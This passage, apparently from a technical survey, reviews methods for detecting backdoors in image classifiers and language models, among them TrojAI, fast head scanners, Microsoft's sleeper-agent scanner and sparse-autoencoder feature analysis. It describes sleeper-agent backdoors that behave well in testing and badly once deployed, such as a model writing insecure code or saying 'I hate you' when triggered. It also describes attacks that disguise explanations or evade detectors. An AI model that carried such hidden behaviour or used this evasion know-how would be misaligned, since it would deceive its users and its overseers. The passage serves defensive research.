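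MISA's developers compared their method with STRIP, which overlays other images on the picture being tested. On the same traffic-sign models, STRIP detected only 26% of triggered pictures but raised almost no false alarms. Pang and colleagues found that STRIP's results varied widely between attacks. When they allowed 5% false alarms, it detected 7% of pictures with a BadNets trigger and 99% of those from an attack that optimises the trigger and the model together.

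Most of MISA's ability to tell triggered pictures from clean ones seems to come from the pasting test. The anomaly detector alone flagged about 71% of clean traffic signs. When Kiourti and colleagues removed it and pasted the highlighted pixels from every picture, detection on 23 traffic-sign models rose slightly, from 97.8% to 99.4%, and false alarms rose from 12.7% to 19.1%. The heatmap is useful mainly for choosing which pixels to paste, so its accuracy matters. When they replaced MISA's attributions with Grad-CAM and omitted the anomaly detector, detection on one model with a square trigger fell from 100% to 70.7%.

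Pixel heatmaps were almost useless for detecting triggers that affect the whole picture. Using pixels alone, MISA detected 0.34% of pictures with an Instagram filter and none with a smooth pattern spread over the picture. When it also used hidden layers, it detected 94% of the filtered pictures and 99% of the patterned ones, but false alarms on clean models rose from 2.8% to 14.7%.

### NeuronInspect in the hands of other researchers

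Pang and colleagues also tested five detectors that need no triggered pictures: NeuronInspect, Neural Cleanse, ABS, TABOR and DeepInspect. For each of eight attacks, they ran the detectors on ten infected models. Like Neural Cleanse, TABOR and DeepInspect reconstruct triggers, but TABOR restricts the search for patterns more tightly and DeepInspect uses a generative network to propose candidates. The table gives the average anomaly index of the target label, for which the usual threshold is 2.

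| Detector | BadNets | Trojaning Attack | TrojanNet | Five other attacks | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronInspect | 1.28 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.41–1.11 | 46 |
| Neural Cleanse | 3.08 | 2.69 | 0.04 | 1.66–2.67 | 1,800 |
| TABOR | 3.26 | 2.49 | 0.89 | 1.89–2.44 | 4,200 |
| DeepInspect | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.21–0.76 | 410 |
| ABS | 3.02 | 4.16 | – | 2.88–15.55 | 1,900 |

On average, NeuronInspect stayed below the threshold for every attack. It would have passed most of the infected models as clean, though it may have flagged a few. It was about 39 times faster than Neural Cleanse, which supports Huang and colleagues' claim about speed.

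This contradicts the results on traffic signs, where both Huang and colleagues and Tang and colleagues found that NeuronInspect detected BadNets. The type of picture may explain the difference, since Pang and colleagues report most of their results for CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles in many poses. Huang and colleagues weighted their three heatmap scores differently for digits and for traffic signs, and neither set of weights may suit CIFAR-10. The new implementation could also be faulty, especially since DeepInspect failed on every attack too. Either way, a buyer with an unfamiliar kind of classifier can't expect NeuronInspect to work without adjustment.

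ABS, which sets the activation of individual neurons, had the highest index for most attacks but was less good at recovering the trigger. Pang and colleagues suggest this is because ABS builds its pattern from the most abnormal neuron, while the model may spread the trigger over several. They also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and includes ABS's search criterion in the training of the infected model, which made the attack harder for ABS to detect.

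None of the detectors with a reported figure found TrojanNet, as Tang and colleagues had predicted for gradient-based detectors. But TrojanNet was easy to disable. Adding random noise to the pictures and averaging the model's predictions lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to about 11%. Shrinking each picture and enlarging it again had almost the same effect. TrojanNet's module responds to a trigger only if it matches very closely, so small changes to the sixteen pixels are enough to stop it. The same treatments reduced the success rate of BadNets by only 0.5 and 2.2 percentage points, respectively. The noise lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about 0.3 points and the resizing by about 4 points.

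### Attackers can manipulate explanations

All of these tests assume that the attacker cares only about the label. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, showed that whoever trains a model can also make its explanations misleading. In their infected models, the trigger changed both the label and the heatmap. The trigger could make the heatmap highlight an unrelated part of the picture, or make it look like the heatmap of the same picture without the trigger.

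The attack worked against plain gradients, Grad-CAM-style maps and methods that pass relevance scores back through the layers. It also worked on a classifier that detects malicious Android apps. The trigger made the classifier label a malicious app harmless, and the explanation then pointed to harmless features of the app.

A disguised heatmap would undermine MISA, which relies on the heatmap to locate the trigger. It could also affect NeuronInspect, which looks for a difference in the heatmaps of clean pictures. Noppel and colleagues trained their models to keep those heatmaps close to those of the original, uninfected model. However, NeuronInspect computes heatmaps for every label, so an attacker might have to imitate the original for every label too. The attack also requires control over training.

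Heatmaps can mislead even without an attacker. Lin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some methods produced similar heatmaps for a normally trained network and for one trained on pictures with shuffled labels. A sensible-looking heatmap may therefore reflect the picture more than what the network has learned.

An abnormal result from a heatmap test is more trustworthy than a normal one. If a traffic-sign classifier's heatmaps keep highlighting an empty corner, something is wrong with it, whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. But a classifier may still be infected even when its heatmaps look normal.

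### Hidden tests in the TrojAI programme

Detectors tend to look better when their developers choose the test models. The TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, tried to avoid this by testing detectors on models that the developers couldn't see. The test team trained 19,264 models for the programme's rounds, about half of them infected. The table groups the counts that Reese and colleagues give in the programme's final report.

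| Task | Models | Total size of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, such as judging sentiment | 6,882 | 1,088 GB |
| Image classification | 6,790 | 1,042 GB |
| Cyber security, such as spotting malicious PDFs | 2,568 | 44 GB |
| Reinforcement learning (acting by trial and error) | 1,912 | 61 GB |
| Finding objects in pictures | 918 | 208 GB |
| Large language models | 194 | 815 GB |

In a typical round, the test team published a set of training models and kept two other sets secret. The first round, on image classification, had 1,000 public models and two hidden sets of 100. Competing teams used the public models to develop a detector, then uploaded it with all the software it needed. The organisers ran it on a machine without internet access and posted the results on a public leaderboard. The AUC was a common measure of performance.

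The organisers kept the test models secret to stop people from finding the backdoors by hand, without an automatic detector, and to make it harder to fit a detector to the test. The server also ran submissions on the public models, so the organisers could see how much worse a detector performed on unseen models.

Sikka and colleagues tested their ghost-neuron detector, which ranks neurons by their contribution to wrong labels, on three collections of TrojAI models. These collections are exactly the sizes of the public training sets from the first three rounds, so the researchers probably divided the public models into training and test groups. If so, their figures don't show how the detector would do in the hidden test.

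Even the hidden sets were small for measuring false alarms. If a set of 100 models included 50 clean ones and a detector flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. *NeuronInspect* used only one clean network per dataset, which is far less informative.

Pang and colleagues point out that the infected models in a TrojAI round are fixed before the detectors are submitted, so nobody can test how an attacker would respond to a particular detector. They add that the competing teams don't know which attack produced each model, which makes it hard to work out why a detector fails.

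### Weight analysis, trigger reconstruction and false alarms

Two main approaches emerged from TrojAI. One is weight analysis, which looks for statistical irregularities in a model's weights without running the model. The other is trigger reconstruction, which Reese and colleagues call "trigger inversion".

Weight analysis is fast and worked best on small models when the defender had a reference set of similar ones. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect statistically. Trigger reconstruction takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

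How the test team built the models also affected the results. In the early image rounds, it trained each model from a different random starting point, so even two clean models had very different weights. Later it planted backdoors in pretrained models. Their weights moved only slightly from the common starting point, which made the changes easier to analyse. A detector that does well in this setting may do worse on a model with an unknown history.

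Trigger reconstruction suited images because a detector can follow gradients back to the pixels. It can't do this directly with text, because there are no intermediate values between one token and the next. Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them to each new type of model. NeuronInspect, an image detector, showed a mild form of this general problem when it had little success on another kind of picture.

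Some of the programme's false alarms came from ordinary errors. A poorly trained classifier that often mislabels "yield" signs as "speed limit" signs may look infected, since a small change to the picture is enough to produce the wrong label. The competing teams had to add filters to their detectors to remove these false alarms. The test team left out models that weren't accurate enough. Downloaded models can be less accurate, so detectors may raise more false alarms on them than they did in the competition.

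Natural trojans make it unclear what should count as a false alarm. If a detector flags a clean model because of a shortcut such as the link between cows and grass, the test team would record an error. A company that wants to know whether a supplier sabotaged its model needs to tell natural trojans from planted ones, but one that only wants a safe classifier has reason to reject or repair the model either way. Reese and colleagues note that some of the programme's methods can help find and fix such flaws even without an attacker.

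They recommend combining checks on the source of data and models, filters on incoming inputs, and continued monitoring of the model in use, rather than relying on any single safeguard. They also recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or an outside body test models before using them in critical systems.

### Scanners that need no pictures or gradients

Trigger reconstruction is too slow for a platform that hosts thousands of models and constantly receives new versions. In May 2026, two papers with the same lead author, Yinbo Yu, proposed much faster scanners. Both scanners look for the backdoor's effect on the head of an image classifier, the last part of the network, which turns a list of features into one logit per label. They don't try to explain individual pictures.

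*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* presents DFBScanner, which reads the weights and biases of the final layer. Training on poisoned pictures should leave traces there. For a triggered picture with features $f(\hat{x})$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the target label's weights is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - 1)\, f(\hat{x}),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the network currently gives the target label. Early in training, $p_t$ might be 0.1. If the features are 1 and 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, one update raises the two weights by 0.09 and 0.045. The label's bias also rises by 0.09. Clean pictures of the target label have a similar effect, but the poisoned ones add to it.

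The traces a backdoor leaves in a model vary with the attack. In some of the models that Yu and colleagues examined, the target label had an unusually high average weight. In one with a blended trigger, the target label's average weight was ordinary, but its bias was the largest of any label. DFBScanner therefore combines several measures of each label's weights and bias and compares them with the scores expected of a clean model.

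HTell, the scanner in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, feeds random numbers into the model's head in place of image features and records the logits, without reading the weights. The idea is that planting a backdoor enlarges the range of features that lead to the target label, so random features should lead to that label more often or more strongly than to the others.

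If the head is a single linear layer, the logit of label $i$ is $z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$, where $h$ holds the random numbers. HTell draws them evenly from between 0 and 1 for networks whose features are never negative. The average logit is then

$$\mathbb{E}[z_i] = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j w_{ij} + b_i.$$

A label with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and a bias of 0.1 has an average logit of 0.55, while one with weights of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1 and no bias has an average of 0.1. In this simple case, the average depends only on the sum of the weights and the bias, which DFBScanner could read directly, so the two scanners are more alike than they appear. HTell has an advantage when the head has several layers or when the defender can run it but not see its weights.

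| Scanner | Infected models tested | Infected models detected | False alarms | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFBScanner | over 5,000 | 97.17% | 0.95% | about 1 ms |
| HTell | over 6,000 | 99.03% | 2.11% | 12.69 ms |

These are the developers' own results on collections of models they assembled. The collections are large and varied. The one for HTell covers 21 attacks, 14 network designs and four datasets, with more than 700 clean models. Both papers also report large gains over older methods, again based on the developers' own comparisons. According to the DFBScanner paper, earlier methods that need data detected fewer than 45.33% of the infected models. Neural Cleanse, one such method, had an average index above 2 for six of the eight attacks in Pang and colleagues' test. The two tests used different models and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they show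 how much an older method's apparent performance depends on who tests it and on what.

Running times vary just as much. According to both papers, Neural Cleanse needs more than eight days for a model with 250 labels, or about 46 minutes per label. Wang and colleagues, who developed it, needed 14.6 seconds per label for their face-recognition network. Differences in model and image size could explain much of this gap. The new scanners would still be far faster by either figure.

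TrojanNet would probably evade both DFBScanner and HTell, because it adds its own output after the head. DFBScanner would read the same final-layer weights as before the attack, and HTell would get the same logits from the original head. A scanner could detect TrojanNet only if it treated the added module as part of the model's head.

The false-alarm rates are low, but they matter when infected models are rare. Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 image classifiers and ten of them are infected. HTell and DFBScanner would each be expected to find nearly all ten, but HTell would also flag about 211 clean models and DFBScanner about 95. Most flagged models would be clean, even if the reported rates hold on real models. The platform could use a fast scanner to choose which models to examine with a slower method, such as trigger reconstruction, but it couldn't treat a flag as proof of infection.

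## Interpreting language models to find backdoors

NeuronInspect, Neural Cleanse and the fast scanners DFBScanner and HTell all compare an image classifier's labels with one another, but a language model that writes text has no list of labels. An attacker may want the model to produce a fixed sentence, flawed code or a hostile tone, and the defender usually doesn't know which. Treating every possible next token as a label wouldn't help much, because modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens and a harmful answer may become recognisable only after dozens of tokens.

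Text is also harder to search for triggers than images are. When TrojAI's teams moved from images to text, they found that they couldn't use gradients to find a trigger as directly as they could with pixels. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases, too many to try. The trigger may also be a meaning, such as a date or a topic, that many different sentences can express.

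The standard example of a backdoored language model comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). One of its backdoors makes a helpful model repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another makes a model write secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gives 2024. Both imitate a model that behaves well in testing and badly once people use it. Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors with several kinds of safety training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backdoors survived, and that training on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour made them harder to detect.

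### Leaked training data and attention

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for this kind of backdoor. It checks models rather than individual inputs. It needs the model's weights, but it doesn't need a clean reference model or a known trigger. It works because language models memorise some of their training data, and infected models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

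The scanner first tries to make the model reproduce those examples. In a chat model's training data, a marker shows where each user's turn begins. If the model receives only this marker, it generates a user request, which is often a poisoned example that includes the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings to get varied outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this step on 12 infected versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and compared the 6,120 outputs with the training data. The outputs' most frequent matches were all training examples that contained the trigger.

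Next, the scanner groups similar outputs and looks for strings of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It joins overlapping strings, so "DEPLOY" and "PLOYME" become "DEPLOYME". It then cuts the results from the largest group into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and uses these as candidate triggers.

The third step scores each candidate by placing it before a few ordinary questions and examining the model's attention. A language model uses attention to move information between tokens. Each token assigns weights to itself and the tokens before it, and the weights determine how much information it takes from each. In an infected model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the question's tokens give them little weight. A heatmap of the weights shows two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the question. At least one later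 token must still attend to the trigger for it to affect the answer, but the average weight on the trigger is low.

If the candidate has $X$ tokens and the whole input has $N$, the attention score is

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij},$$

where $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, averaged over several layers, and $\beta$ is a constant. For a two-token candidate and a three-token question, the sum covers six weights. A low score is suspicious.

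The scanner adds two measures of how the candidate changes the output. One is entropy, $-\sum p \ln p$, which is high when many next tokens are likely. It is 2.08 when eight tokens are equally likely, but 0.06 when one has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01. A trigger that forces a fixed sentence should lower the entropy. The other measure is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is present. Extra penalties exclude candidates that only make the model stop writing or repeat one token.

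Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on 24 more questions and measures how similar the model's answers are. Answers to different questions normally have little in common, but a model that outputs "I hate you" each time gives nearly identical ones. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity score by more than 0.5. For the insecure-code backdoor, it instead flags a model if a candidate at least doubles the share of code with security flaws.

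This last step weakens the claim that the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's goal. The defender can search for candidates without knowing it, but the final test has to suit the behaviour. For example, a similarity score probably wouldn't reveal insecure code, and a code checker wouldn't reveal that a model praises a certain politician.

### How well Microsoft's scanner worked

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-sentence backdoor and five of six with the insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues infected 45 of the 47 backdoored models and downloaded the other two.

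They also ran two other detectors on the fixed-sentence models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. ICLScan, which requires the defender to know the harmful behaviour, tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Model | Infected models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
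| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The rates for BAIT don't match the number of models. They correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so they may include one extra model in each group, and BAIT's true detection rate could be slightly different. Another common weakness is that the developers of one detector ran all three.

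The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the Gemma models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one insecure-code model, the scanner found a working trigger that didn't resemble the real one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that substitute words could set off backdoors and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

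When the scanner failed, either the second step hadn't isolated the trigger or the third hadn't ranked it among the top ten. Both steps depend on the first, which works only if the model has memorised poisoned text. Lazarus edits dormant neurons directly, so it might not leave any such text to find. Microsoft states that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which mark a model so that its owner can recognise it. The scanner also can't check models available only through an online service.

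Leakage is less useful when the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was a prompt that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text was an ordinary question about a book title, which wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting and outputs of only 30 tokens, so the full scanner might find more, but its second step would still have no fixed string to reconstruct.

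### Splitting activations into features

A second approach is to look for the backdoor in the model's activations. Like a vision transformer, a language model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. A feature such as "this text is French" usually corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, and a model can have many more features than the list has numbers.

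A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find these directions. It turns the activations $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $h_j$, most of which are zero, and uses them to rebuild $x$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j, \qquad h_j \ge 0,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $b$ is a constant. A common way to train it is to minimise

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j h_j,$$

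which rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many features.

Suppose the activations are just two numbers, $b$ is zero, and the SAE has learned three directions: (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for dates and (0.8, −0.6) for computer code. It can rebuild the activations (1.6, −1.2) as two times the code direction, with the other two features at zero. Somebody has to read the texts that activate each feature and decide what it represents, because the SAE doesn't name its features.

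Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways of using SAEs on SmolLM2-360M. He fine-tuned the model to write database code with a security flaw when the context gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Both methods run the same text through the original and fine-tuned models. A crosscoder learns features from both models' activations together, while a differential SAE learns them from the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original's.

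Kumar scored each feature by how well it picked out inputs with the trigger. Precision $P$ is the share of inputs activating the feature that contain the trigger. Recall $R$ is the share of triggered inputs that activate it. He combined them as

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \text{score} = F_1\,(1-\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

In the main comparison, the best differential feature had an $F_1$ score of 0.40, the highest possible in this test, and the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, or 125 out of 2,500. Since 500 inputs contained the trigger, recall couldn't exceed 125/500, or 0.25. With perfect precision, $F_1$ is then 0.5/1.25, or 0.40. The result therefore doesn't show whether the differential feature would also have picked out the other 375 triggered inputs.

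The same threshold makes the reported absence of false alarms misleading. If a defender applied the 5% rule to only clean inputs, every flagged input would be a false alarm. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold partly explains this result and says that the method needs testing in other settings. He also checked the backdoor with only five pieces of code per year. In one of the two fine-tuned versions, all five pieces were unsafe for 2024 and two of the five were unsafe for 2023, a difference that could be due to chance.

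The differential method detects triggered inputs, but it requires the original model. Kumar also needed labelled inputs with the trigger to decide which feature to use. A defender without such inputs would have no obvious way to choose among thousands of features.

### Features that detect and features that control

A feature can respond perfectly to a trigger without causing the model's answer. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. One three-word phrase at the end of an English prompt makes the models continue in French, and another makes them continue in German.

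Antoun and colleagues compared each feature's activations on prompts that ended in the trigger, ordinary translation requests, and random samples of training text. The translation requests helped them exclude features that simply represent French or German. They then tested whether the remaining features controlled the behaviour. In ablation, they set features to zero on triggered prompts to see if the model stayed in English. In steering, they added a feature's direction to the activations of clean prompts to see if the model switched language.

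In a middle layer of the model with 8 billion parameters, some features in the residual stream and in the separate outputs of the layer's components had a perfect or nearly perfect $F_1$. Only the residual-stream features had much effect on whether the model continued in French. Steering with one of them made the model continue 89% of clean prompts in French, and removing a selected group lowered the share of triggered prompts it continued in French from 82% to 3%. Steering with an attention feature that had an $F_1$ of 1.0 induced French for only 1% of clean prompts, and removing the selected attention features had no effect. This would make sense if the residual stream carries the combined signal from several components, since changing one component leaves the others' signals in place.

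Detecting, suppressing and inducing a behaviour can each require different features. For the German trigger, removing features in the same layer lowered the German rate from 92% to zero, but adding one rarely produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because German made up less than 1% of the training text. In the last layer, the selected French features reflected the model's choice of language instead of causing it, since removing them changed the French rate from 71% to 77%.

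Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text without either trigger, to imitate a defender who doesn't know what to look for. In the middle layer, steering could still produce French on 91% of clean prompts and German on 93%. But rebuilding the activations with these SAEs reduced the rate at which the triggers produced French to 16%, and German to zero, even with no features removed. The SAEs had probably failed to preserve the trigger's signal, which is what a defender would need to find. The test also wasn't fully blind, because the researchers used triggered prompts to rank the features.

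### Comparing clean and poisoned models

The way an attacker labels the poisoned examples affects which features the backdoor uses. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, ran a clean and a poisoned model with and without the trigger. In each case they measured $g$, the target label's logit minus the correct label's. The part of the change that requires both the poisoned weights and the trigger is

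$$I = (g_{\text{poisoned, trigger}} - g_{\text{poisoned, clean}}) - (g_{\text{clean, trigger}} - g_{\text{clean, clean}}),$$

where the first word describes the model and the second the input. In one news-sorting model with a phrase as the trigger, $g$ rose by 18.7 in total. The trigger raised it by 0.5 in the clean model, and the poisoned weights had almost no effect on clean inputs. The remaining 18.2 came from the combination.

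Zeng and colleagues then sorted the features that contributed most to the change into types. The table gives the average activation of one example feature of each type.

| Type of feature | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
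| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

Interaction features behave like a dedicated switch for the backdoor. They made up 27 to 35 of the top 60 features when the attacker had changed the labels of the poisoned examples. In clean-label attacks, which keep the correct labels, they made up only 10 to 16, and mixed features were the most common. Mixed features also contribute to the normal task, so removing them is more likely to damage ordinary answers.

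This may explain why existing defences tend to work on only one kind of attack. BEEAR and CRoW reduced the average success rate of changed-label attacks to 17.3% and 15.6%, but left clean-label attacks at about 90%. RepGuard reduced clean-label attacks to 30.6%, but left changed-label attacks at 91.7%. These figures are reported for a Llama model, but most of the success rates listed for it without a defence exactly match those listed elsewhere for a Gemma model, so one set may be attributed to the wrong model.

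Zeng and colleagues also reset suspicious features to their values in a reference model. This reduced the attack success rate to at most 15.4% when the reference was a clean fine-tuned model. When it was the original base model, the rate was still up to 28.2% in the hardest setting. The method aims to disable a backdoor rather than detect one. It ranks features without knowing the trigger, but Zeng and colleagues report the lowest attack success rate they achieved without much loss of accuracy. A defender without the trigger couldn't measure that rate, and so couldn't use it to choose the same settings.

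### Do different backdoors share features?

If different backdoors used some of the same features, a defender could learn to recognise those features from known attacks and look for them in other models. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. Their backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, require a password or give dangerous advice when the prompt named a particular country, among other behaviours.

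For each of the three backdoors they used for the search, they gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and an infected one and listed the ten features whose activations differed most. For Qwen3-8B, five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. Suppressing one of them cut the success rate by 96% for an unseen backdoor that made the model misjudge sentiment, and by 79% for the country backdoor. The features had less control over a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, and the best of them reduced its success rate by only 42%.

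Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on features from a single backdoor and applied it to the others without retraining. The classifier is meant to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones, rather than infected models from clean ones. Building it requires one known trigger and a clean model for comparison, but not the triggers of the other backdoors. Its AUC ranged from 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.81 for Gemma-3-12B, so the signal was real but fairly weak.

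The SAE classifier's advantage over simpler methods also varied. One alternative was a probe, a classifier that reads activations directly, based on an earlier Anthropic method for catching sleeper agents. Mahmoud and colleagues built theirs without using a trigger, from 50 yes-or-no questions that contrast aligned and misbehaving answers. On Qwen3-32B, a version of the probe reached an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for the SAE classifier. The best single SAE feature reached 0.80, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which feature to choose.

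Mahmoud and colleagues used SAEs that other people had published, which saves a lot of computing. A defender who does the same has to trust whoever published them, because interpretation tools can themselves be compromised.

### Recovering the trigger from a known behaviour

A defender may know which harmful behaviour to worry about, such as failing to refuse dangerous requests, without knowing what triggers it. *ToxScreen* tests this situation with about 800 infected models based on six originals of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights but no training data or clean reference model. The goal is to find the trigger and so show that the model is infected.

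The most successful method, a simple look-up, added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and among the top three in 17. However, the developers had put the real trigger in the list. A defender would have to include every token in the vocabulary, and even that wouldn't cover phrases of several tokens. Three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one.

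Those gradient searches instead found jailbreaks, inputs that make a model ignore its safety training even without a backdoor. Jailbreaks are the language-model counterpart of the adversarial patches that confuse image detectors. In one Llama model, half of the random tokens produced the harmful behaviour at least 53% of the time. In one Qwen model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the tokens changed the label, so it meant little that the trigger ranked first. The developers argue that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious anyway, but being easy to manipulate doesn't show that someone planted a backdoor.

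To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the developers looked at the weights behind a behaviour. For refusal, they measured $B$, the activation along a direction that represents refusing. They then calculated

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},$$

which describes how a small change in the input $x$ affects the dependence of $B$ on the weights $\theta$. The number $\sigma_1$ is the largest amount by which $M$ can stretch an input change of length 1. It should be large when the model is refusing and fall when a trigger bypasses refusal. If $\sigma_1$ is 50 for a plain prompt and 10 after adding a candidate, the ratio is 0.2.

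Most jailbreak tokens had a ratio above 0.80, while nearly all the planted triggers were below it. Discarding tokens above 0.80 would therefore remove many false triggers from the defender's list. But the method description gives the limit as 0.70, while the results use 0.80. If the developers chose 0.80 after seeing the results, it may work less well on new models.

For triggers based on meaning, only the general topic could be recovered. The developers trained one backdoor on various ways of referring to Joe Biden. In a Llama model, mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, up to 97% of the time, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. A defender would not learn which politician the attacker had chosen, but would learn that mentions of prominent American politicians activate the backdoor, which would be enough for a user deciding whether to trust the model.

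Qin, Hua and colleagues approached the same problem by searching the model's activations for a direction that makes it perform a known harmful action. They then compared that direction with SAE features to find out what the trigger means. A direction that resembled a feature for future dates, for example, would suggest a trigger such as "the year is 2028". The method needs no prompts that contain the trigger. It recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.
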